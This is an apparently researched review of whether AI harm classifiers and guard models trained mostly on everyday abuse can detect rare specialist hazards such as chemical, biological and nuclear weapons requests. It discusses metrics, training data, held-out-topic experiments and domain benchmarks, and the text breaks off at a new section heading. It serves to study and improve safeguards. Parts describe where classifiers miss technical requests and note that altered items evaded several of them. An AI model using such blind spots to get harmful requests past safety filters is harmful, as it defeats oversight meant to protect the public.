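# Do Harm Classifiers Generalize from Common Abuse to Rare Specialist Hazards?

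## What is a harm classifier, and what would it mean for one to generalize?

A harm classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system, the system's response, or the whole exchange as harmful or acceptable. Companies run these classifiers alongside a chatbot's main model, where they can block a message before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. To build one, developers have people or other models label many thousands of example texts, then train the classifier until its outputs mostly match the labels.

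Most of those examples concern insults, threats, sexual content, theft, fraud and other everyday misuse. The requests that could do the most damage are rare and may use the language of chemistry, biology, nuclear physics, medicine or finance. Specialist hazards are rare, severe harms that require knowledge of a technical field to recognize. The standard case is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A classifier generalizes if it also detects harms unlike those it learned from, but harms can differ in several ways, and a classifier can handle one kind of difference and fail on another.

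### What goes in and what comes out

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a clear example of a harm classifier. It is a language model with seven billion parameters that takes four inputs: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI's, the conversation itself, and a format for the answer (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it lists the numbers of the violated categories on the next line.

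A language model gives a probability to every word it might produce next, and the classifier's score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first word of its output. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier labels everything that scores above it "unsafe". Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also causes more false alarms.

*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard model with a simpler scheme, in which the operator writes the policy as a yes/no question about the text. The model computes a raw value for each answer, z_yes and z_no. The score is exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)), and the threshold is 0.5.

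### Four kinds of safeguard

Llama Guard and Shieldstral are guard models, harm classifiers that developers build on a language model and release for use alongside other models. Anyone can download Llama Guard and test it, which is why so much of the public evidence concerns guard models.

A provider-side filter is a harm classifier that an AI company runs on its own service. It can block a request regardless of how the main model would have responded. Outsiders usually see only that something blocked the request, not the classifier's score or the threshold for blocking.

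A probe takes in the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, rather than the text itself. Probes are usually small and take little compute to run, since the main model has already done most of the processing. If the main model knows chemistry well, a probe could in principle use that knowledge, which a small separate guard model may lack.

Model refusal is when the main model itself declines a request. This behavior comes from the model's own training and doesn't require a separate classifier. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) both distinguish safety that developers train into a model from safety that they add outside it. When a commercial chatbot doesn't answer a request, a tester may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a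 filter blocked it, so a study that counts unanswered requests measures some mixture of the two.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, separates guards that check a model's input from guards that check its output. An output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. This is useful for specialist hazards because an answer often reveals more than the question did.

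### Counting the errors

The counts below come from da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), who ran the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on 6,361 prompts for *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 4,241 | 1,520 | 5,761 |
| Harmless prompts | 29 | 571 | 600 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (4,241 of 5,761, or 74%). The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags (29 of 600, or 4.8%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (4,241 of 4,270, or 99%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.85 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier that flags few of the harmful items has a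 low F1 even if its precision is high.

The precision figure is inflated because nine in ten of these prompts are harmful. The same classifier would have much lower precision on ordinary traffic, where harm is rare. Recall also depends on the test set, so a recall figure means very little without it. Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, reports 94% recall for English prompts on Meta's internal test. More than half of the harmful prompts in the table come from a collection of adversarial phrasings, and the two tests also define harm somewhat differently.

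### From comment moderation to guard models

The earliest widely used detectors screened what people wrote to each other. Perspective API, a Google tool for moderating online comments, scores toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity. Toxicity here roughly means rudeness that drives people out of a discussion.

OpenAI's moderation work covered a wider range of harms. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on five top-level categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They had no category for weapons. Even these familiar harms were rare in real use, with self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. Accuracy is a useless measure when harms are this rare, because a classifier that labels everything acceptable is almost always right.

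The OpenAI team used active learning to find more harmful examples. The current model scores a large pool of traffic, and people label the texts with high or uncertain scores, along with a random sample. This raised the yield of harmful examples by a factor of 10 to 22, depending on the category. It probably helps least with harms that the current model confidently scores low, because labelers would see those only in the random sample.

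Markov and colleagues also ran into distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on. They measured its effect with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of harmful items in the test. A model trained on some 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's own traffic. When the team added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labeled ones from that traffic, the self-harm score rose to 0.621. The extra volume of data surely helped, so shift doesn't explain the whole improvement. Still, the public examples prepared the model badly for self-harm, even though it is a common harm compared with rare specialist hazards.

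Llama Guard came a year later. Inan and colleagues objected that the existing tools enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish the user's words from the AI's. Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and NVIDIA's Aegis models followed the same general design. Llama Guard 4 has twelve billion parameters and also handles images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for that version lists 14 default categories, which operators can rewrite.

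### Where the training examples are

The first Llama Guard is a useful example because Inan and colleagues published how many prompts fell into each category. They started with prompts people had written to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models, and Meta's in-house red team labeled them. Of the 13,997 prompts, 7,228 were labeled safe, 3,915 criminal planning, and 1,750 violence and hate. Only 166 were labeled "Guns & Illegal Weapons", a category that combines firearms and explosives with chemical and biological weapons. The team set aside a quarter of the data for evaluation, which left about 125 weapons prompts for training. The number about chemical or biological weapons must have been smaller.

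Later datasets are larger, but it is harder to tell how many of their examples cover rare hazards. For Llama Guard 3, Meta reused the first version's English data and added human and synthetic examples for the new categories, but the model card does not give counts per category. Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 samples, some from the same Anthropic data, in 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. The finer categories came from annotators' own descriptions of content that fit no other category, and Ghosh and colleagues call them sparse. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues combined 24 public datasets into roughly 97,000 prompts, 67.9% of them safe. They merged weapons with violence because there was too little public data on weapons for a separate class.

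Categories with few examples need special treatment during training. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues removed the extra weight they had given to rarer classes in one small test model, F1 for self-harm, their scarcest category, fell from 0.57 to 0.20. This was a single run, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

Benchmarks can correct the imbalance by design. AILuminate, an industry benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, has two prompt sets, each with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Weapons of mass destruction therefore make up a twelfth of the prompts. The prompts represent "naive" and "knowledgeable" users, but the knowledgeable users have only a basic idea of how AI safeguards work, and neither type is an expert adversary.

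Most current taxonomies are partly based on work by MLCommons. Llama Guard 2's 11 categories already included separate entries for indiscriminate weapons and specialized advice, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for that version.

| Taxonomy | Where CBRN sits | Where professional advice sits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, Markov and colleagues | No category | No category |
| First Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues | Within "Guns & Illegal Weapons" | No category |
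| Llama Guard 3, Meta | "Indiscriminate Weapons" | "Specialized Advice" |
| AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues | "Indiscriminate Weapons", with high-yield explosives | "Specialized Advice" |
| Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues | No category of its own; the nearest is "Guns/Illegal Weapons" | "Unauthorized Advice" |
| Merged public data, da Cruz Filho and colleagues | Within "physical harm", with violence | "Harmful advice" |

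The "specialized advice" category in these lists is easy to mistake for specialist hazards. In AILuminate, it covers financial, medical, legal or electoral advice given without a disclaimer, and claims that something dangerous is safe. Annotators are instructed not to check whether the advice is correct. A classifier could do very well on most of this category by learning to recognize disclaimers, so a good score is not evidence that it can detect grave harms in medicine or finance.

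### Three meanings of generalizing

Generalizing to a new category means detecting a kind of harm that was absent from training. Developers usually test this with a held-out category. They remove every example of one kind of harm, train on the rest, and then measure recall on the removed examples. In a fair test, the classifier is still given the policy for that category and lacks only the examples. *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3% on a similar test, which uses a separately designed taxonomy of 52 narrow categories, some of them new to the model. That is impressive for a model of three billion parameters. However, a language model wrote the test texts by rewriting harmless ones, and the designers chose categories that do not overlap. Real requests are messier, and nothing in the setup ensures that the test texts are technical.

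Generalizing to technical vocabulary is different because the category is familiar and only the language changes. A classifier may have learned about weapons from plainly written text and then be given text with the same aim in laboratory terms. There is some reason to expect it to do worse on the technical text. Markov and colleagues deleted words from their training texts for as long as the harm score stayed above 0.8, and the average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. A few words were therefore enough to keep the score high. The team estimated that about 97% of those words were indeed unsafe, so the classifier had mostly found the right ones. But when a decision relies on so few words, it depends on whether training linked those particular words to harm.

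The same dependence can produce false alarms. Islam and Surdeanu give the example of "kill", which mostly appears in unsafe prompts but is harmless in a question about ending a computer process. Technical fields have many such terms because much of their language is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm.

Some requests are dangerous in ways that only someone who knows the field would recognize. They may contain no alarming words and fit no obvious category, and a lay reader would take them for coursework. To label them correctly, a classifier needs some representation of what the answer would enable someone to do.

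The difficulty with specialist hazards may start with the labels. The AILuminate guidance permits common knowledge and forbids help that goes beyond it, such as combining scattered information into a plan. This rule is sensible, but annotators need to know what counts as common knowledge in the field to apply it. The guidance also gives truly ambiguous cases the benefit of the doubt. The Aegis 2.0 instructions suggest asking whether a text causes discomfort and looking up unfamiliar words in a dictionary or online. Both methods work well for threats and slurs, but they could easily lead annotators to label a harmful text about a specialist hazard "safe". A classifier trained on those labels would learn the mistake, and more data from the same annotators would not fix it.

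Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may misjudge content that requires knowledge beyond its training data. The Llama Guard 3 card includes a similar warning about categories that need up-to-date facts, such as defamation, intellectual property and elections. The reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to weapons, which are not among the examples in that warning.

The remedy depends on why the classifier fails to generalize. A clearer policy text may be enough when the category of harm is new, and examples in a field's own language may fix errors caused by unfamiliar vocabulary. When only a specialist can infer the danger, developers probably need a more knowledgeable model, specialist annotators, or both.

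### When the rule was never there

A classifier can also miss a harm because the policy doesn't cover it. This is scope mismatch, and in test results it looks the same as a failure to generalize.

In the Llama Guard evaluation, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.798 on prompts about guns and illegal weapons, compared with 0.035 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.054 for Perspective. Random guessing would score about 0.02, given the mix of weapons prompts and safe ones. Rarity doesn't explain the two low scores, because self-harm prompts were even rarer (89 against 166) and OpenAI's tool scored 0.417 on those, while Perspective scored 0.107. OpenAI's tool had a category for self-harm and Perspective did not, but neither had one for weapons. These results suggest that a classifier built to detect abuse learns very little about weapons. They don't show how well either tool would have done if it had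 been given a rule covering weapons.

With guard models, the mismatch can be deliberate. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the example's label to "safe", so that the model would judge only by the categories in the policy. If an operator leaves weapons out of the policy, "safe" is the correct output for a weapons request. Anyone testing such a model has to check the policy text before drawing conclusions from its misses.

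Tests across datasets tend to combine new wording, new kinds of harm and different definitions of harm. After training on Aegis 2.0, Islam and Surdeanu's largest model reached an F1 of 87.5 out of 100 on that dataset's own test, 79.0 on WildGuard's and 70.0 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts. Each of these differences could account for part of the drop. Benchmarks such as PolyGuard, which draws on the written rules of particular fields, also raise the question of which harms a classifier is meant to cover.

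### How an average hides a tail

Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful prompts, 980 common and 20 specialist. One classifier flags 99% of the common prompts, about 970, and none of the specialist ones, so its overall recall is 97%. Another flags 97% of each group, so its overall recall is also 97%. You can't tell from overall recall that the first classifier misses every specialist prompt.

Weapons prompts made up 166 of the 6,769 harmful prompts (2.5%) in the first Llama Guard's data, so missing all of them would have lowered overall recall by 2.5 percentage points. Artificial Analysis therefore advises operators in high-stakes settings to prioritize recall on harms in their own domain over aggregate F1.

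One partial remedy is to average over categories instead of prompts. In the example, the average of 99% and 0% is 49.5%, low enough to expose the failure. da Cruz Filho and colleagues use macro-F1, which is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each category. This approach works only when the rare hazards have their own category. On the AILuminate prompts in their test, Llama Guard 3 did best on physical harm, with an F1 of 0.775. That category combines violent crime with CBRN, so the score could be high even if the model did poorly on the CBRN prompts.

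## Does learning about common harms carry over to harms left out of training?

Learning about common harms often carries over to harms left out of training, at least when the missing harm resembles one in the training data. But the experiments mostly use everyday harms, and several measure how a language model answers rather than what a classifier flags.

### Why transfer might fail

Training adjusts a classifier to lower its average loss. The loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If 1% of the examples concern specialist hazards and p is 0.5 on each, raising p to 1 on all of them would lower the average loss by 0.01 × 0.693, or about 0.007. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.96 on the other 99% would lower it by about 0.010. A small improvement on common harms can therefore lower the loss more than a complete fix for the rare ones. In the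 first Llama Guard's training data, weapons prompts of all kinds made up just over 1%.

A classifier trained mostly on common harms can still learn rare ones, since a large model can fit both and developers can change how much each example counts in training. Focal loss does this by multiplying −ln p by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.5 keeps 25% of its loss and one at p = 0.95 keeps 0.25%, so training concentrates on the examples that the classifier gets wrong. No weighting helps with a harm that has no examples, and some schemes favor typical cases. Islam and Surdeanu use a focal term in LEG, their small classifier that also highlights the words behind each decision. They scale the term by how strongly a word leans toward safe or unsafe text in the training data, and set it to zero when the word's label differs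 from its usual one. A word that is nearly always harmless but dangerous in one technical context would get no extra weight there.

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts, because training reinforces any feature that separates harmful examples from harmless ones, and a few alarming words may be enough. To test how much LEG depends on such words, Islam and Surdeanu masked the three words it scored as most unsafe in each prompt, then ran it again. They also measured its false positive rate on XSTest, a benchmark with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The results for the largest version of LEG depend heavily on the training data.

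| Training data | F1 on the same dataset's test | F1 with three words masked | False positive rate on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.8 | 37.8 | 22.0% |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 56.8 | 11.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 77.7 | 1.6% |

The more LEG relied on a few words, the more harmless prompts it flagged. Three datasets are too few to establish a relationship, and removing three words probably affects long prompts less than short ones. Still, the architecture is the same in every row, so the reliance on surface cues seems to come largely from the data. A miss is the more serious error with specialist hazards, because a harmful technical request may contain none of the words the classifier learned to rely on.

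Small models may also lack the knowledge to see why a technical text is dangerous, though the evidence is indirect. LEG comes in three sizes, from 22 million to 304 million parameters. After training on Aegis 2.0, the largest version led the smallest by 3.4 points of F1 on Aegis 2.0's own test, 9.3 points on WildGuardMix and 13.4 points on ToxicChat. Size mattered more on unfamiliar data, as you would expect if larger models draw on knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on general text. But after training on WildGuardMix, the smallest and largest versions both scored 81.6 on Aegis 2.0. None of these tests isolates technical text, so they can't show whether larger models do better because they know more about a field or because they have a better grasp of language in general.

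Finally, annotators without the relevant training may mislabel technical text. It is hard to say how often this happens, but safety labels are unreliable even for ordinary text. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined two widely used datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers. A language model judged 82.2% of the preferred answers in one dataset unsafe, and 87.2% of the rejected answers in the other safe. Annotators had picked the less harmful answer in the first dataset, which was often still harmful, and the more helpful answer in the second. A developer who labels the preferred answers "safe" and the rejected ones "unsafe" will therefore train on many wrong labels.

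Automated checking also makes errors. Kumar and colleagues' judge model agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it labeled a harmful response safe. *Shieldstral* discarded training examples whenever a language model disagreed with the dataset's label. This probably removes a lot of noise, but if the model misses the danger in a technical text, the filter will also discard a rare, correctly labeled example.

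### Why it might work anyway

The language model underneath a guard model has already processed a lot of text about chemistry, medicine and finance, so safety training only has to connect features the model already has to the label "unsafe". If the model represents what a laboratory procedure is for, plainly worded examples of harm might be enough to make that connection for technical text as well.

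Different harms may also produce similar activations inside the model. Each text produces a vector of activations x, and the simplest classifier computes w·x + b and flags the text when this is above zero. If every kind of harm moves x in roughly the same direction, training on fraud and threats will find a w that also works for weapons. But specialist harms that move x at right angles to w won't change the score, however many everyday examples the classifier has learned from.

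A classifier trained with a written policy learns to compare a text with a description, which could also help it handle categories it has never encountered. But a rule against helping with chemical weapons is useful only if the classifier can recognize text that would provide such help.

### Removing topics from the training data

Islam and Surdeanu tested transfer directly in their classifier, LEG. They randomly picked four topics from WildGuardMix, removed every training example about them and retrained LEG. The labels were still just "safe" and "unsafe", so LEG only had to flag prompts about the missing topics, not name the topics.

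| Removed topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Performance barely changed on three of the four topics when they were left out of training. The small changes for fraud and violence mean little, because the test set's 1,725 prompts are split among safe prompts and 14 categories of harm.

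The F1 scores understate the drop in recall for copyright. WildGuardMix assigns topics to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test set presumably contains no safe ones. If so, precision is 100% and F1 equals 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. Recall on copyright would then have fallen from 77% to 45%, meaning LEG missed more than half of the harmful prompts.

LEG's weaker result on copyright may be because copyright has no obvious relative among the topics that stayed in training, while the other three removed topics do. When disinformation was removed, LEG still learned from a separate category on misinformation that causes material harm. Fraud overlaps with cyberattacks and the misuse of private information, and violence overlaps with hate speech. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns higher-level signals of unsafe behavior rather than words specific to a topic. That may be right, but the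 three good results would look the same if the remaining topics shared vocabulary with the removed ones.

None of the four categories left out of training is a specialist hazard. Cyberattack, the most technical of the 14 categories, stayed in training. Copyright may still be the most informative of the four for specialist hazards, because a request that infringes copyright can look ordinary to a reader who doesn't know what makes it a violation.

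### Changing the dataset or the policy

Evaluating a classifier on a different dataset is a harsher test. After training on WildGuardMix, the largest LEG scored an F1 of 87.7 on that dataset's own test set, 81.6 on Aegis 2.0 and 61.7 on ToxicChat. Part of the 26-point drop on ToxicChat occurs because it is a harder test, since the same model reached only 78.6 after training on ToxicChat. The remaining 17 points are a better estimate of the loss from mismatched training data.

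New vocabulary doesn't seem to be the main cause. Islam and Surdeanu matched each test prompt with the most similar training prompt and calculated their word overlap, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The overlap was below 0.3 for 79% of ToxicChat prompts compared with WildGuardMix's training data. It was below 0.3 for 93% of WildGuardMix test prompts compared with Aegis 2.0's training data, yet LEG still scored 79.0 on that transfer. Differences in how the datasets define harm and how much of it they contain are more likely explanations.

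A classifier can also catch most harmful prompts and still have a low F1 because it flags too many harmless ones. The middle-sized LEG, trained on ToxicChat, caught 89.5% of the harmful prompts in that dataset's test, but only 54% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. A better threshold raised its F1 from 67 to 75. For a rare hazard, flagging too many harmless prompts is easier to fix than giving harmful requests low scores.

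*Shieldstral* tests whether a written policy can make up for missing examples. The developers first trained the model on public datasets, including 45.2 million text samples, then tested it on policy questions from a separately designed taxonomy. Precision was 90.8% but recall was only 46.0%, so being able to read the policy was not enough to make up for the missing examples. The developers then added 4.4 million generated samples, many of which pair one harmful text with a question about the category it violates and another about a similar category it doesn't. Recall rose to 95.0%, but precision fell to 75.9%.

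This is good evidence that a classifier can learn to follow unfamiliar policies, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The same language models wrote the generated training samples and the test samples for this comparison, so the classifier may have benefited from a familiar style. The developers used different language models for the final benchmark, where the finished classifier reached an F1 of 91.3%. A larger OpenAI guard model, which has 20 billion parameters and reasons before it answers, reached 94.1%.

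Ten of the test taxonomy's 12 top-level classes also have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy. The test category for weapons of mass destruction corresponds to "Indiscriminate Weapons", so that hazard wasn't left out of training. The negative examples are themselves harmful texts, taken from neighboring categories. An error on these tests therefore means Shieldstral confused two kinds of harm or failed to match a text to its category, not that it declared a dangerous text acceptable.

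### Is there one direction for harm?

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared representation by training 55 linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe learned one kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons, from ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. Each probe's weights form a vector, giving 55 directions. The team then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. In all but one layer of the model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the sum of squared singular values.

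A shared direction for harm would make transfer easy, but some of the direction found here could reflect differences in style between datasets. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, while the harmful ones came from another dataset. The probes also gave high scores to harmless words such as "say" and "top", which suggests they had picked up patterns unrelated to harm.

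The probes' performance on new data supports this suspicion. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on test items from the original data. Shah and colleagues then combined the probes into one classifier that uses the highest of the 55 scores, and tested it on 100 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school math problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. The middle layers did better on the harmful prompts than the first and last layers. On a second model, Qwen2 7B, the combined classifier too often labeled harmful prompts as safe.

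The team removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These were also highly accurate, so the activations contain more information about harm, or about the difference between the datasets, than a single direction captures. The harmless examples were math problems, which are easy to distinguish from harmful prompts. A probe could do this without being able to tell a dangerous chemistry question from homework.

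### Evidence from models' own answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights that a language model needs to produce harmful answers. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on a set of harmful answers to estimate how the loss would change if the weight were zero. They then set the weights that contributed most to harmful answers to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. Removing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks designed to bypass refusal.

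To test transfer, the team pruned weights selected using one kind of harm and measured the effect on another. The five kinds were hate speech, malware, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. For each pair, they first removed examples that belonged to both categories, such as malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one kind of harm substantially reduced the other in almost every pair. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably but barely overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions.

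The pruning result is the strongest evidence of a shared mechanism, but it concerns how models generate harmful content, not how they detect it. After pruning, the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them nearly as well as before. Orgad and colleagues found that detection and generation rely on largely separate weights. Different harms could therefore share a mechanism for generation without sharing one that a classifier could use.

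Safety training also seems to create much of the separation between harmful and ordinary abilities. Pruning that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than five points reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 47.5% in the version without safety training. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be closely tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse. If so, hazards that safety training barely covered might fall partly outside that mechanism, though the five categories in the experiment can't show this.

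The curriculum-learning study by Kumar and colleagues measures the effect of having few training examples of a harm category. It uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the safe answer in a pair over the unsafe one. The standard version presents the pairs in random order. Kumar and colleagues' version starts with easy pairs, where the untrained model's own answer is already closer to the safe one, and gradually moves to harder ones. They applied both versions to three models with eight or nine billion parameters each, whose original safety training had been removed, then sorted the test prompts by how common each category was in the training data.

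| Share of harmful responses | Categories under 5% of training data | Categories with 5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 29.7% | 16.5% |
| Curriculum training | 7.5% | 4.4% |

Before this training, the models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark, so even standard training with thin coverage seems to have helped a lot. Compared with standard training, the curriculum lowered the rate of harmful responses by 22.2 percentage points in the rare categories and 12.1 in the common ones, a difference Kumar and colleagues emphasize. In proportion, though, the drops were nearly the same, at 75% and 73%. The curriculum therefore made the models safer in both groups but did little to close the relative gap. The rate in the rare categories was 1.8 times that in the common ones under standard training and 1.7 times under the curriculum.

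Frequency explains only part of that gap. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and illegal activity 26.1%, yet under standard training their rates of harmful responses were similar, at 24.2% and 21.6%. The rate was zero for child sexual abuse, which made up 0.9% of the prompts. Some of the highest rates were in categories where people may disagree about what counts as harm, such as political campaigning. A model may therefore need very few examples of a harm that is easy to recognize. This is discouraging for specialist hazards, which can be very hard to recognize, but the study has no separate CBRN category that would test the idea. All its rare categories also had at least some training examples, so it did not test harms left out of training.

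### How far an everyday topic can stand in for a specialist hazard

When researchers remove an everyday topic's labeled examples from the training data, the model has still been trained on most of the topic's language. Words for violence, for example, still appear in prompts about hate speech and were common in the underlying model's pretraining data. By contrast, a specialist hazard can combine a new category with unfamiliar vocabulary and a need for expert knowledge.

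A held-out everyday topic is probably a fair substitute for a specialist hazard described in plain words, because a blunt request for help with a weapon has a lot in common with requests about violence and crime. A classifier could well catch such a request without any examples. An everyday topic is a poor substitute for a request whose danger only a specialist would notice. Failures on everyday topics may be more informative than successes. If LEG misses more than half of the copyright prompts when it has no examples, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a harm that is just as hard to notice and also requires knowledge of chemistry.

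*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a specialist test, though it again tests a model's own answers. The researchers started with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but not safe, and that gave harmful responses to over 90% of harmful prompts. They then trained it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 about harassment, with safe answers based on one of four ethical frameworks. Chemical and biological harm was a held-out category. Two other language models screened 700 candidate harassment prompts for content about it, and the team removed the two prompts they flagged.

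All four resulting models were much safer than the original, both on a general benchmark and on the held-out category. Even the worst model trained on a single kind of harm gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original, although Del Pinal and colleagues don't report that figure specifically for the chemical and biological prompts. The harassment examples had surprisingly broad effects.

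However, the held-out category is less specialized than its name suggests. At least one of its prompts is an everyday question about buying illegal drugs, which a model could refuse without knowing any chemistry. The safety tests also contain only harmful prompts, so a model would improve its score by refusing more of everything, including routine biology questions. Testing the model on harmless technical questions that resemble the harmful ones would show whether it had learned to recognize danger or only to refuse more often.

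## How do general-purpose classifiers score in specialist fields?

General-purpose harm classifiers catch most requests about CBRN weapons written in plain English. In finance, law and medicine, published recall ranges from 0% to almost 99%. Some of that range reflects real differences in ability, but much of it comes from the policy the testers gave each classifier, the threshold they set and what they counted as harmful.

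### Nineteen classifiers in eight domains

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 items from eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. The researchers started with over 150 policy documents, such as platform rules, bar association opinions and guidance from financial regulators. They used language models to turn these into more than 1,000 rules in over 400 risk categories, then to write items that break each rule, along with harmless items for comparison.

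The method for creating harmless items differs between domains. For social media, a model made the purpose of each harmful item safe while changing as little as possible, which produced matched controls, harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones. For finance and law, a model wrote five harmful and five harmless requests for each rule, then reworded the harmful ones to make their intent less explicit. Social media also has far more items than law (84,412 versus 3,658).

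The table gives recall for seven of the classifiers. The social media column is the mean over three kinds of platform.

| Classifier | Social media | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 87% | 77% | 64% | 50% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 84% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 43% | 83% | 87% | 36% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58% | 61% | 66% | 29% | 76% |
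| OpenAI omni-moderation | 15% | 9% | 5% | 0% | 47% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 3% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% |

Only some classifiers have lower recall in specialist fields than in general ones. WildGuard misses far more in law than on social media, while Granite Guardian does slightly better in finance than on social media. Cybersecurity is the most technical of the domains, yet 14 of the 19 classifiers had their highest recall there, so technical language alone doesn't prevent detection. Hacking and malware appear in many safety taxonomies and public datasets, so the classifiers had probably been trained on plenty of examples.

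Classifiers score low on code for a different reason. An item in that domain counts as harmful if the code contains a security flaw or treats groups of people unfairly, even if the person asking has no bad intent. To label these items correctly, a classifier would have to audit the program rather than recognize a dangerous request.

Context helped in both computing domains. Of the 14 classifiers that scored well enough for Kang and colleagues to compare, 12 did better on conversations than on single messages about code, and 13 did so for cybersecurity, with an average gain of more than five points of F1. Kang and colleagues also took harmful items that five of the strongest classifiers had all caught and altered them to evade detection. WildGuard missed 20% of the altered items, and the other four missed between 65% and 93%. Recall on unaltered items is therefore a poor guide to recall against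 someone trying to evade the classifier.

### High recall for the wrong reason

Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall on law of all 19 classifiers, at 87%, but it also flagged many harmless items, so its recall alone doesn't show that it generalizes well. Kang and colleagues report F1 and recall for every domain, from which precision can be calculated as P = F1 × R / (2R − F1). About half of the items are harmful, so random guessing would give a precision of about 50%. The results below are approximate because the published scores are averages over several subsets.

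| Classifier | Precision, social media | Precision, finance | Precision, law |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 67% | 99% | 95% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 62% | 95% | 87% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79% | 53% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 49% | 49% | 49% |

In law, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 flagged about as many harmless items as harmful ones. A likely reason is their "specialized advice" category, which could lead them to flag any request for help with a contract or an investment, whether or not it involves fraud. The first Llama Guard, which lacked that category, caught only 14% of harmful finance items, but about 97% of the finance items it flagged were harmful.

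WildGuard's result in finance is much better. It caught 77% of the harmful items, and almost everything it flagged was harmful. Its F1 was higher in finance (86.5) than on social media (about 75), even though its recall was lower. But the harmless finance requests were probably easier to recognize, because none were made by lightly editing harmful ones.

Llama Guard 3 1B performed no better than chance even on social media. Its average F1 was 0.485, and flagging half of all items at random would give about 0.5. Kang and colleagues still use it as evidence that small classifiers can beat large ones, because the eight-billion-parameter version averaged 0.423. Granite Guardian is better evidence, since its smaller model scored 0.774 and its larger one 0.749, though the difference is small.

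### What changed between versions of Llama Guard

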